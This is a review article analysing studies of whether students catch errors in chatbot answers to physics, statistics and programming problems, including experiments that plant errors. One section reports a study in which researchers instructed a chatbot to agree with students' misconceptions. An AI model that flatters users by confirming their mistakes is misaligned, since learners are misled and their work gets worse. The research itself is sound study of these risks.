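Students accepted wrong answers in 6 of 76 judgements, a false acceptance rate of 7.9%, and rejected right answers in 16 of 76, a false rejection rate of 21.1%. They therefore judged wrong answers more accurately than right ones. Deutsch and Oca write in their results that students were "less accurate at rejecting hallucinated solutions than at accepting correct ones", but this contradicts their own table, and they state the result correctly in their discussion.

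The 7.9% false acceptance rate is based on six acceptances in 76 judgements of only two wrong answers. Allowing for sampling error alone, this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 16%. The choice of questions also matters. Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from a single question on electricity and magnetism, and the eligibility rules let in students who had never taken that subject. With two different wrong answers, the false acceptance rate could easily have been several times higher.

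Answers to multiple-choice questions are also easier to judge than worked solutions. A student can answer the question, see that GPT-5.1 chose a different option, and reject its answer without reading the rationale. Most engineering students should be able to do this on a basic concept question. The model's errors may also have been easy to spot because it worked from screenshots, and people are good at reading the kind of diagram that models misread. Neither advantage helps a student find a missing term in a page of algebra.

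Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI tools more often made fewer correct judgements (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025, where ρ is a rank correlation). They present this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations, but the score counts correct judgements on all four questions, and in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a right answer. At most six students accepted a wrong answer. The correlation may therefore come mainly from frequent users rejecting right answers rather than accepting wrong ones.

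The correlation between chatbot use and worse judgement doesn't establish causation, since students who find physics hard may both use chatbots more and judge answers worse. Students who felt more confident about detecting AI errors also did slightly worse (ρ = −0.301), but with 38 people that could be chance (p = 0.066). Most students reported high confidence in their individual judgements whether they were right or wrong. Students accepted wrong answers six times, several of them with high confidence.

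### Two classes with opposite results

Deutsch and Oca used errors that GPT-5.1 had made unprompted. An instructor at Harford Community College in Maryland instead looked for errors that would be hard for students to see, prompting ChatGPT by trial and error until it made mistakes like those beginners make. *Can students spot AI’s physics errors?* (2024), a conference talk, describes how the instructor used these in an introductory class of nine students in autumn 2023. In some tasks the students knew that an answer was wrong and had to find the mistake. In others they had to choose between two contrasting answers or decide whether a single answer was right.

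In one task, a 1 kg mass is attached 0.1 m from one end of a 1 m rod of negligible mass, and the rod turns about the other end. GPT-4 calculated the moment of inertia as 1 kg × (0.1 m)² = 0.01 kg·m². The mass is 0.9 m from the axis, so the answer should be 0.81 kg·m², 81 times larger. The formula and arithmetic are right and the 0.1 m appears in the question, so only a reader who pictures or sketches the rod will catch the error.

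The class averaged 54.1% on these tasks, even though the grade included answers revised after group discussion. The same students averaged 75.7% on concept quizzes and 80.4% on exams. The instructor thinks that judging an answer takes critical reading as well as the physics needed to produce one. That seems plausible, but the instructor had chosen the errors because they resembled student mistakes, which alone could have lowered the grades. Nine students and three or four tasks per session are too few to determine which explanation is right.

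Results from a class at Penn State Brandywine suggest the opposite. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes how 24 engineering students critiqued chatbot solutions in their exams without being told whether each solution was right. They averaged 21.15 out of 25 on the critiques, compared with 19.1 on ordinary problems. Partial credit probably explains some of the difference. A student who can't start an ordinary problem may get almost no marks for it, but can usually say something sensible about a solution they are given.

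In Rape's data, students did worse at judging a solution than at solving the problem on only one of the eight questions, which was about stress concentration in a bar. The critiques averaged 18 and the ordinary version 21.25. Rape had asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a solution that was 85% correct, as for another question in the set, but judged the result to be fundamentally flawed. The lower scores on critiques are worrying, but each group had only 12 students, so they are at most a hint.

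Rape's materials also include a problem about a rigid beam, held by a pin and two rods, for which Claude wrote a solution with deliberate errors and then listed them. The list is unreliable, and a marker who used it would have penalised students for correct answers. Claude listed one equation as wrong, but its "correct" version is the same equation multiplied by −1. The solution also leaves out the vertical force from the pin, which isn't on the list. Finally, Claude wrote in the list that both rods must stretch equally. Because the beam turns about the pin, one rod stretches four times as much as the other, given the distances in Claude's solution.

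### Withholding acceptance

Suárez and González found far more caution in Montevideo than studies at Göttingen or Duke had. None of their 20 trainee physics teachers accepted a correct chatbot solution after one reading. Before anyone mentioned AI, the trainees had listed three features they would examine in a classmate's solution. They then worked in small groups for about 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field of a charged rod before asking a chatbot to solve it. Seventeen used ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 mini and three used Gemini 3 Flash.

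The rod has length L and charge Q, spread evenly. The task is to find the field at a distance d from one end, measured at right angles to the rod. Each small piece of the rod contributes a little field in a slightly different direction, so the solver has to add up the contributions with an integral. For the component pointing away from the rod, the result is

E = kQ / (d√(L² + d²)),

where k is Coulomb's constant. Eight trainees had solved the problem fully or in part. The other 12 had not reached a consistent result, mostly because of the integrals, and they had trouble following the same integrals in the chatbot's solution.

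| | Leaned towards valid, wanted to check something | Did not accept | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved it fully or in part | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Did not solve it | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The two groups gave similar verdicts for different reasons. Trainees who had made progress compared the solution's signs, units and steps with their own work. One of them hesitated to accept it because the chatbot used vectors differently from the class, which is a reason to read more closely but doesn't indicate a mistake. One trainee who was stuck said they could not accept the integration steps without knowing whether they were correct. Another trainee withheld acceptance "not because I think it is wrong" but because the solution skipped steps that seemed important.

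Those reactions are sensible, and a careful student could hardly do better after one reading. But they don't count as detecting errors, because a trainee who can't follow an integral would be just as unsure about a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot had given E = kQ/(d(d + L)) instead. This wrong formula has the right units and gives the correct result in both of the limits that students have to consider in the problem. Very far from the rod, where the rod should act like a point charge, it gives kQ/d². Very close to the rod's end, where the rod should act like a line that extends infinitely in one direction, it gives kQ/(Ld).

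The formula is wrong in between, and when d equals L it gives a field 29% too small. It is the correct formula for a point beyond the end of the rod and in line with it, which is another standard exercise, so a chatbot that misread where the point was could produce it with a flawless derivation. Of the 20 trainees, the eight who had made progress with the integral would have had some chance of noticing the error. The other 12 would presumably have said they wanted to check something first, as they did with the correct solution.

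Whether such caution helps depends on what the student does next. One trainee planned to ask the chatbot to explain its integrals and substitutions step by step. This might help the trainee learn to integrate, but it would not check the solution independently, because the explanation comes from the same chatbot. Suárez and González warn that asking a tool to explain a step is different from understanding the step. They also note that more trainees might have accepted the solution straight away if the problem had been simpler.

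### The effect of asking for a verdict

All these studies ask students to judge whether an answer is right, which prompts them to look for mistakes. The Duke students rated their own ability to detect AI hallucinations before they saw any answers, and half of the answers were wrong. At Göttingen, the survey opened by asking whether a chatbot's answers are always correct, and 50 of the 85 students who responded strongly agreed that they are not. Students there also saw four answers to each question, and disagreements between the answers hinted at errors. If one has the solid cylinder winning and another the hollow one, at least one must be wrong. The researchers told students not to compare answers, but students could not simply forget the ones they had already read.

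In interviews about their ordinary use of chatbots for *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, all 21 upper-secondary science students said they compared a chatbot's answer with what they already knew. They typically turned to outside sources only if doubts remained, especially when a lot was at stake. One student who had memorised photosynthesis from a textbook noticed at once that a chatbot had mixed up its two stages. The students may have described their own checking too favourably, but their accounts fit the rest of the evidence. A quick comparison catches an error only if it conflicts with something the student knows, so it misses errors about things the student has never learned, such as the spin energy of the rolling sphere.

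Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, shows how much this difference in attitude could matter. The theory assumes that every solution arouses some suspicion, that wrong solutions arouse more on average, and that people reject a solution when their suspicion passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the average suspicion for right solutions and the average for wrong ones, and a lower threshold means more caution. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong solutions, the Duke results imply that the averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart. The table keeps skill at that level and changes only the threshold.

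| | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duke students | 21% | 8% |
| Less cautious | 13% | 13% |
| Trusting | 5% | 28% |
| Very trusting | 1% | 54% |

A more trusting attitude could raise the false acceptance rate from 8% to over half, even if students were just as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The rate was 57% when students solved physics problems with ChatGPT at hand. The students, problems and models differed too much for the calculation to explain that figure, and pooling 38 people and four questions into one curve is a rough approximation. Still, a low false acceptance rate in a survey doesn't guarantee a low one when students work at home.

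Students' trust in chatbots is also partly reasonable. If a chatbot got 4 of 100 solutions wrong, a student who accepted and rejected solutions at the same rates as the Duke students would reject about 24, of which only four would be wrong. Few students would keep rejecting so many correct solutions through a term of homework. After enough false alarms, they would start to accept solutions more readily, and so would miss more of the wrong ones.

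Asking people whether an answer is right can also narrow what they look at. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*, Sadidi and Prestel (2024) asked 39 trainee physics teachers to judge GPT-3.5's answers to teaching tasks, using set criteria. Thirty-eight did not notice that the tasks themselves lacked context. Students judging a chatbot's solution could similarly miss that the physics problem is underspecified.

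## Studies of students solving problems with a chatbot

*Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2024) studied students in a situation closer to homework, where they want to finish the problem and nobody asks them to judge the chatbot's answer. Twenty-seven students at two German universities had half an hour to work on four hard physics problems and could use ChatGPT freely. By the researchers' count, the students accepted 57% of its wrong answers, compared with 7.9% in Deutsch and Oca's study at Duke.

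### Four Olympiad problems in half an hour

The problems came from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, and needed only school physics. Krupp and colleagues reworded them so that they could be solved without a picture. They also made sure that ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, could not solve the problems directly and that a Google search did not turn up a page with the solutions. Both tools could still give hints. A comparison group of 12 students worked on the same problems with Google.

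Students who used ChatGPT averaged only 1.04 points out of 12, and those who used Google averaged only 1.83 (p = 0.02). Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero, compared with one of the 12 Google users. ChatGPT did not make up for weak physics knowledge, since students who did well on a short unaided test beforehand also tended to score higher with ChatGPT (rank correlation τ = .37).

The ChatGPT group's lower score does not establish that ChatGPT made students worse at physics. The researchers recruited the two groups differently, and nine of the 12 Google users took part online. Krupp and colleagues argue that people working online may have given poorer answers, in which case the true gap would be larger. But those students were unsupervised, so they could also have found help that the others did not have. And since no group worked without a tool, the lower score could mean that ChatGPT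 misled students or just that Google helped them more.

For 62% of the ChatGPT users' answers, the final result also appeared in the student's conversation with ChatGPT. Another 28% were the students' own answers, and the rest were blanks and a few guesses. The 27 students earned about 28 points in total, and a complete answer was worth three, so at most nine of their 108 answers could have received full marks. Of the roughly 67 answers that matched something in the ChatGPT conversations, at least 58 were therefore wrong or incomplete.

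The students may not have believed all the answers they handed in. A student with two minutes left and no idea of their own loses nothing by handing in an answer they doubt.

### What the 57% counts

Krupp and colleagues added buttons to ChatGPT's interface so that students could rate its answers as good, neutral or bad. The students sent 272 prompts and rated 165 of the replies, 47% of them as good, 29% as neutral and 24% as bad. Two physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct. The researchers report that students rated 57% of the wrong answers and 91% of the right ones as good.

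These figures conflict if they include neutral ratings. If 22% of the answers were right, students must have rated 0.22 × 91% + 0.78 × 57% ≈ 64% of them as good, but the reported share is 47%. Excluding neutral ratings resolves the conflict, because good ratings made up 47/(47 + 24) ≈ 66% of the rest. So the 57% almost certainly means that 57% of the non-neutral ratings of wrong answers were good. Counting neutral ratings as not accepting the answer lowers the false acceptance rate to roughly 40%, and also lowers the 91% for right answers.

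Which figure is better depends on what students did with the answers they rated neutral. For homework purposes, a student who rated an answer neutral and then copied it has accepted it. This probably happened quite often, since many final answers matched ChatGPT's, but the published figures do not link ratings to final answers.

Two other figures from the study are easy to confuse with this one. The abstract's "nearly half" seems to be the share of all answers that were wrong but that students took to be right (0.78 × 57% ≈ 44%, excluding neutral ratings). About two-thirds of the answers that students rated as good were wrong, mainly because the researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve. That proportion would be far lower for an ordinary problem set today.

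The students rated right answers as good much more often than wrong ones, so they did not accept answers indiscriminately. In a later questionnaire, they put the correctness of ChatGPT's answers at an average of 58 out of 100. They were more trusting than the Duke students, but trust does not explain the whole difference, because they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on these problems. In the signal detection model, people with the Duke students' skill who trusted ChatGPT enough to accept 57% of wrong answers would have rejected only about 1% of right ones, whereas the German students rejected 9%.

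The difficulty of the problems could explain much of that. Unlike the Duke students, who had basic concept questions, hardly any of the German students could solve the problems themselves in the time they had, so they had little to compare ChatGPT's answer with. The figure also comes from just 27 people and four problems, and "good" may sometimes have meant "useful" rather than "correct". It is decent evidence that accepting wrong answers can be very common when students can't solve the problems themselves, but the exact number deserves little weight.

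### Pasting the question in

Krupp and colleagues report that students pasted the question in unchanged for 42% of their ChatGPT prompts but only 4% of their Google searches. The paper's counts (84 of 173 classified prompts) give 49% for ChatGPT, but the contrast is large either way. The researchers see this as a sign that students thought little about the problems, and one student described copying everything in and doing nothing more.

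However, whether students paste a question into a chatbot is a poor measure of how much they think. Search engine users have to pick out keywords because a search engine can do little with a whole paragraph, but students have to give a chatbot the whole question. When Borse and colleagues left three words out of a problem, o4-mini's solution was wrong. How students respond to an answer matters more. In the German study, 36 of the 173 classified prompts asked ChatGPT to explain part of an earlier answer or to correct a mistake the student had found.

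Mirza and Rebello (2025) observed what can happen when students put a problem in their own words. For *Help or Hype?*, they gave 49 students at an American community college two versions of an unfamiliar problem in a graded quiz. Someone on a platform throws a firecracker at 10 m/s, the wind gives it a constant horizontal acceleration of magnitude 7 m/s², and it lands directly under the thrower. The students had to find the height of the platform. In the first version, which they solved alone, the throw is horizontal. In the second, the throw is at 30°, and the students could use ChatGPT but could not simply paste in the question and have it solved.

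The horizontal motion has to be solved first because the vertical equation contains two unknowns, the time and the height. If the firecracker is thrown 30° upwards, its initial horizontal speed is 10 cos 30° ≈ 8.66 m/s. It has to return to its horizontal starting point, so 8.66t − 3.5t² = 0 and t ≈ 2.47 s. Substituting this time into the vertical equation gives a height of about 17.6 m.

The problem doesn't give the direction of the acceleration, so the solver has to infer from the landing point that it is against the throw. A student who leaves the landing point out of the prompt therefore gives ChatGPT no way to find either the direction of the acceleration or the time. Mirza and Rebello report that students whose scores fell had often left out such details, and that ChatGPT's replies to them tended to contain errors. The most common errors were getting the direction of the acceleration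 wrong and trying to calculate the time from the vertical motion.

The student whose score fell furthest, by 8 points, had solved the first version correctly without help. This student's prompt left out the word "magnitude". The word might have hinted that the direction still had to be worked out. The student who gained most, 10 points, kept the word and also asked what the acceleration meant, so the comparison can't show that the word made the difference. The error of putting the acceleration in the direction of the throw could be caught, because the firecracker would then never come back, but the problem states that it lands under the thrower.

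Time pressure probably made checks like this less likely in the German study. Participants had half an hour for four Olympiad problems, or seven and a half minutes each. They said in interviews that they had to trade correctness for speed, and one handed more of the work to ChatGPT as time ran out. A student finishing homework at midnight may be under similar pressure, unlike one revising a week before an exam.

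### Having something to compare

A few of Mirza and Rebello's students used ChatGPT mainly to check work they had already done, and they found and corrected errors in its replies. This is what one would expect if detecting errors depends on having one's own answer, but the researchers don't report how many students did this or how many wrong replies the others accepted.

Their scores are weak evidence on this point. From the first version to the second, the 39 students who used ChatGPT gained 0.43 points on average, while the ten who did not use it lost 1.8 (p = 0.06). Those ten had chosen not to use it, often because they felt confident. Five of them had scored 87% or more on the first version, so their scores could fall much further than they could rise. Mirza and Rebello conclude that most users benefited from ChatGPT, but only 14 of the 39 scored higher with it.

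In a Swedish case study, *Generative AI as a lab partner*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024) looked more closely at what students do when they have nothing to compare. They filmed 19 high-school students, in seven groups, using sound to make a small polystyrene ball hover. Two loudspeakers facing each other emit sound at 40 kHz, and the waves combine into a standing wave, which has fixed quiet points called nodes where the ball can float. The students had to work out the wavelength from the distances between the speakers at which the ball floats, then multiply it by the frequency to get the speed of sound. The instructions left out the equations so that students would need to consult ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5.

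One group, from the most advanced physics course, got a formula from ChatGPT that gave a speed of sound of about 2,000 m/s. A second formula gave 344 m/s, which seemed more reasonable to them, and they suspected that the first had a problem with units. ChatGPT had in fact given the gas constant in the wrong units. This order-of-magnitude check worked because the students had some idea of how fast sound travels.

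Another group, from the first physics course, was just as careful but knew almost nothing about waves. They noticed that sound from the two speakers sometimes seemed to "strengthen" each other, which is a good start towards understanding standing waves. They asked ChatGPT four questions about how the ball stays up and discussed whether each answer fitted their knowledge and observations. Asking more questions led them away from the right idea, and by the end they believed that the lower speaker held the ball up by pushing air against it.

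The students could have discovered this from the apparatus. It needs an upper speaker, and the ball floats only at certain distances. Neither would be true if the lower speaker were blowing the ball upwards. A third group accepted a similar explanation, in which ChatGPT compared levitation to keeping a ball up by blowing on it from below. A measurement is independent of the chatbot, but students still have to notice that it conflicts with the chatbot's explanation.

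A fourth group gave up on its data, asked ChatGPT for the speed of sound at 22 °C and took its figure of 344 m/s as the result. The figure is correct, so this would count as a success in a verdict task. But the students had the equipment to test the figure and used ChatGPT to avoid doing so. One student trusted the figure because it was "a good average of previous research results".

Seven groups are too few to estimate how often students detect chatbot errors, and the researchers designed the session to make students struggle. The groups differed in prior knowledge, and Kilde-Westberg and colleagues think the careful groups also had a more realistic idea of how chatbots work.

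### Getting right answers wrong

Students can also make mistakes after a chatbot has given them a right answer. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations between Johns Hopkins University students and GPT-4 during short quizzes in autumn 2023. The quizzes covered physics, mathematics, chemistry, economics and public health. In one example, two students asked how heat relates to entropy, and both got the correct formula, heat divided by temperature. One then divided 100 by 293, but the other divided 100 by 20, evidently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins.

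Such failures were common. When students followed correct and relevant guidance, they got the quiz question wrong in 66 conversations and right in 65. The table shows how often students followed each kind of answer.

| GPT-4's answer | Conversations | Student followed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) |
| Right, but did not address the student's question | 47 | 2 (4%) |
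| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Students followed wrong answers almost as often as relevant right ones, and with only 56 wrong answers, the difference could easily be chance. At face value, this looks even worse than the German result. However, another model, GPT-4o, labelled which answers were right and which ones students had followed. Its labels matched human judgments more than 85% of the time, but on fewer than 30 conversations. Since GPT-4o labelled only 18% of the answers as wrong, even a modest error rate could mean that many of those were right.

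Some results suggest that this happened. Students who followed supposedly wrong answers got the quiz question right 17 times out of 30, slightly more often than students who followed right ones. The student who divided by 20 is counted as having followed GPT-4's advice, although according to the explanation printed with the example, the student did not follow it. The 54% therefore only weakly supports the German figure.

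### Newer models, fewer errors to observe

The German and Swedish studies used GPT-3.5, and Mirza and Rebello did not record which version of ChatGPT their students used. According to *When the Answer Is Free* (2026), an article in *Europhysics News*, generative AI can now solve the vast majority of problems physics students meet up to the end of a master's course. Krupp and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for later versions because students' lack of reflection would not change. That is plausible, but students may have good reason to check a chatbot less once it is usually right.

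Students also choose what to ask. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), all the students were sceptical about using AI for physics theory. Those who did use it for theory typically asked for explanations or algebra they felt they could easily double-check. Students who choose their questions this way should miss fewer errors than students assigned four Olympiad problems, provided they are right about what they can check.

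The most recent classroom study, *AI is ready, but are the students?* (Stone, Zhang and Utter, 2026), draws on 134 conversations with GPT-5, collected in spring 2026 from a mechanics class at the University of California, Merced. The students were working on problems about graphs, and a teaching assistant had encouraged them to rephrase the questions and explain the answers. Even so, 52% of the requests the researchers classified were for a procedure to follow, and 26% were for confirmation, such as "Is this answer correct?"

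In a graded assignment at the end of term, these shares fell to 22% and 16%, and a quarter of the requests now involved students thinking aloud or asking what something meant physically. But the marking scheme encouraged this kind of dialogue and the assignment required at least three exchanges, so these results may be weak evidence of how students behave when the conversation isn't graded.

Stone and colleagues did not measure whether students noticed errors, but their results show students relying on the chatbot to check their answers. GPT-5 averaged 84% on a standard test about motion graphs but answered one question correctly in only 40% of attempts, apparently because it misread the graphs offered as answers. A student who had chosen the right graph and asked for confirmation could have been persuaded to change the answer.

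Better models also make false acceptance harder to study because they produce fewer wrong answers. Suárez and González let their 20 trainee teachers prompt the chatbot freely. Half wrote only a short instruction such as "Solve this problem", and every solution was still correct. If a chatbot made mistakes in 4% of its answers, the 272 prompts in the German study would produce about 11 wrong answers, spread across different problems.

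Those few errors would not reach students at random either. Mirza and Rebello's results suggest that students who leave out important information get more wrong answers, and these may be the students who understand the problem least. A high false acceptance rate could then be due as much to which students received the errors as to how hard the errors were to detect. To give every student the same error, researchers have to insert it themselves.

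## Experiments that plant errors in a chatbot's answers

A planted error is a mistake that researchers put into a chatbot's answer to see whether users notice it. The researchers choose a topic, write a wrong statement about it, and set up the chatbot to give that statement when a learner asks about the topic. Because they know which answers are wrong, they can count how many errors learners catch. If a second group uses the same chatbot without the errors, the researchers can also measure how much the errors harm learning by comparing how well the two groups solve problems.

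The main experiments of this kind cover introductory statistics, machine learning and programming in C, not physics. Statistics is the closest to a physics course, because a learner chooses a formula, puts numbers in and gets a number out. A solution can start from a wrong idea and still have correct arithmetic, as in the rolling sphere example. Learners probably decide whether to check an answer in much the same way in physics, but the percentages may differ because a physics student can use units and everyday experience of moving objects, while a programmer can run the program.

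### The trouble with waiting for natural errors

Errors that chatbots make on their own can be very rare. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by an AI maths tutor and flagged factual errors in five.

Natural errors can also be unevenly spread. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), two researchers read 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam and found at least one error in 7% of them. Errors appeared in 11% of the feedback on wrong answers but only 2.6% of the feedback on right ones. Faulty feedback therefore tended to go to students who had already got the question wrong. If those students later did badly, it would be hard to tell whether the feedback had caused it.

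Randomising access to AI does not solve this problem. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o to a random two-thirds of 318 university students learning Python or game theory. All the students then took an exam without it. Those who had mostly copied the model's answers did little better than the group with no AI, while those who had corrected its mistakes scored higher.

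But the experiment randomly assigned only access to the model, not whether students corrected it. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try problems first, question the model's answers or correct them, so the higher scores may partly reflect what they already knew. In game theory, Yi and colleagues classed 24 of the 158 students with access as error-correctors. In Python there were none, because GPT-4o made hardly any mistakes.

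Planting errors solves the problem only if the errors don't depend on what students do. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), school students set up their own chatbots, and another model graded each set-up for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent. This may be a good way to teach careful set-ups, but students with the weakest set-ups get the most errors.

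### Learners of statistics

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, came closer to measuring the harm done by an unnoticed error. They built an introductory statistics chatbot, placed it in a learning environment similar to an online course platform, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics being taught. The study had 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in Stevens News, which is published by Tiffany Li's university.

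The participants worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. They also had an online textbook and could search the web. The researchers told them to report any problems with a chatbot response using the button under it, and offered a small bonus for doing so. These conditions are better for catching errors than those most students have at home, because students there aren't paid to find mistakes.

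On average, learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error. Participants who met errors averaged 25–30% accuracy on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% for the group whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered self-efficacy, a learner's belief in their own ability to do the work, so a student misled by a chatbot may conclude that they are bad at statistics.

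Learners could notice a mistake without pressing the button, so the 15% doesn't mean that they believed the other 85% of the errors. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the Duke result, because Deutsch and Oca's students had to judge every answer. Those students rejected 92% of the wrong answers.

#### Who checked, and who was hit hardest

Many learners checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with something they knew. Li points out that this fails for people with little or incorrect prior knowledge. Other learners, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did.

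Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often. As in the fake-news experiments, this could be because they were more suspicious rather than more skilled.

Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors, but practice scores fell furthest among women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics. Reports alone are therefore a poor guide to harm. For example, a non-native speaker might hesitate to report a mistake because they suspect they have misread the English, but still solve the problem correctly from the textbook. Li and colleagues' findings don't establish this explanation.

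The result for chatbot experience is compatible with Deutsch and Oca's finding that frequent AI users made fewer correct judgements, although the two seem to conflict. Most mistakes at Duke were rejections of right answers, and experience could make people quicker to suspect a chatbot without making them better at telling which answers are wrong.

#### What the design can support

The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that assignment to groups was not fully random, so the groups may have differed from the start. The Bayesian causal inference that Li and colleagues used can adjust for measured differences but not for unmeasured ones. Participants also chose when to use the chatbot, and those who found a topic hard may have asked more questions and so seen more errors.

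Still, the gap in practice accuracy is 30 to 41 percentage points. If the errors had no effect, the group that saw them must have been far weaker at statistics to begin with. The findings about women, non-native speakers and people new to chatbots are less certain because they compare smaller groups within the 177, and those groups may differ in other ways that matter.

Practice accuracy is also a short-term measure. A student who uses a wrong formula from the chatbot may unlearn it in a lecture days later. The harm would last longer for a student studying alone, but a single learning session is too short to measure how much longer.

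### A chatbot that agrees with the student

A chatbot can also mislead students by agreeing with a mistake they have already made. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement with the user. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how sycophancy affected 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning.

The students had to improve two programs, one that predicted whether people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each program for the students to fix, such as a failure to put measurements on a common scale. For each program, students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10–15 minutes to work on it with a chatbot.

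Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, in varying order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another model with access to the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's question and passed them to the chatbot. The corrective chatbot received no further instructions and tended to correct the student. The researchers instructed the agreeable one to validate the student's ideas.

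Bo and colleagues scored each improved program on new data, using a scale where 0% is the faulty program's performance and 100% is its performance with all the proposed fixes.

| | Agreeable chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average improvement | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Standard deviation | 63.0 points | 41.2 points |
| Share of work spent following unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |

The difference in improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), and the 4.8% is indistinguishable from no improvement. The average was so low and the spread so wide that some students must have done worse after the program than before it. Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often and brought them misconceptions at similar rates, but the results differed because one chatbot confirmed the misconceptions.

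The students also rated how confident they were in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot shifted their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one did not. But the number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the chatbots, and the benefit was mainly in how strongly students held the right beliefs.

#### What the 71% did not notice

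After both tasks, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven of the 24 described one chatbot as more agreeable or less likely to offer alternatives. The other 17, or 71%, did not. The paper's introduction says that these 17 detected no differences, but the detailed results show that only 12 saw none. The other five mentioned something else, such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations.

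Students rated the chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, but they sensed that the programs they had worked on with the corrective chatbot had improved more. Some blamed themselves for the difference. One student thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because their questions were uninformed. This was partly true, but the corrective chatbot would have pointed that out.

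The 71% is the share of people who failed to identify a pattern across two short conversations, not a false acceptance rate. A student could miss the pattern and still reject a particular piece of bad advice. Conversely, one of the seven who noticed the difference had spent several turns trying to repair irrelevant code from the agreeable chatbot. The student said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

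The corrective chatbot correctly told another student that the income model was overfitting, meaning that it had fitted the training examples too closely to work well on new ones. The student didn't believe this, left the problem unfixed, and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of agreeable chatbots. The researchers encouraged students to state their theories in their questions, which gave the agreeable chatbot more misconceptions to confirm. The corrective chatbot used a model with access to the solutions, so it had more information than an ordinary chatbot would. And since every student used a chatbot, the results don't show whether the agreeable one was worse than no help.

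The basic risk still applies to physics. In a quarter of the requests that Stone and colleagues classified from ordinary class work at Merced, students asked GPT-5 for confirmation. A student who writes "I set mgh equal to ½mv² for the rolling sphere, is that right?" has included the mistake in the question. If the chatbot agrees, its answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats the student's error.

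### Faulty code and the tests that expose it

Students catch errors more easily when something else flags them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors in computer code for an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. They analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students, where a session is one student's work on one task.

The students described a task in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a C program for it. The platform ran the program on hidden tests, inputs with known correct outputs. If the program passed, the platform asked the same model to add a small bug and used the first version that still ran but failed the tests. In a task to count the negative numbers in a list, one planted bug counted each of them twice. In a task to add binary numbers, another carried a 1 into the first column, where there was nothing to carry.

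When the first program a student saw contained a planted bug, the student's next step succeeded 90% of the time. That step could be a new prompt, which Pădurean and colleagues counted as successful if the resulting program was correct before the platform planted another bug in it. The fairest measure of repair is therefore the success rate among students who edited the code themselves, which was 92%. Half of the edits to planted bugs changed no more than four characters.

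The 92% is consistent with the 15% in the statistics study because the Auckland students didn't have to notice the errors. The instructions included a warning that the model was likely to make mistakes, and when students ran a faulty program, the platform reported the failure and showed them a failed test. The 92% therefore measures how well students can repair code that they already know is wrong. Because the students took no later test, it doesn't measure learning.

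The planted bugs were also easier to fix than the model's own mistakes. When the first program contained a natural error, only 51% of students succeeded at the next step, though the rate was 63% among those who edited the code. Planted bugs usually affected only one line, and they appeared only after a student's prompt had produced a correct program, so the prompt already described the task well. Natural errors often came from a misunderstanding of the task. Experiments that plant small slips in physics solutions could similarly overestimate how well students handle a misread diagram or a wrong choice of principle.

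#### Why physics students have no equivalent

Suppose a student takes the program that counts each negative number twice and runs it on a list with three negative numbers. It prints 6, which is obviously wrong. The student can catch the error without understanding or even reading the code, because they can choose an input simple enough to know the answer in advance.

A physics derivation has no such button, and the easy cases a student could try on the rolling sphere don't distinguish the right formula from the wrong one. An online homework system that marks 6.26 m/s wrong would come close, but like the hidden tests, it would reveal an error without showing that the spin term is missing. Students who hand in written work may get no feedback until they receive their marks.

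Students who can run a program still have to know what to look for. In Bo and colleagues' income task, there were ten low earners for every high earner, so a program that labeled everyone a low earner would be right 91% of the time without finding any high earners. A student who looked only at overall accuracy could think this useless program was working well. The display also showed better measures than accuracy, but the researchers deliberately didn't say which one mattered.

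### Unnoticed, unreported and uncorrected errors

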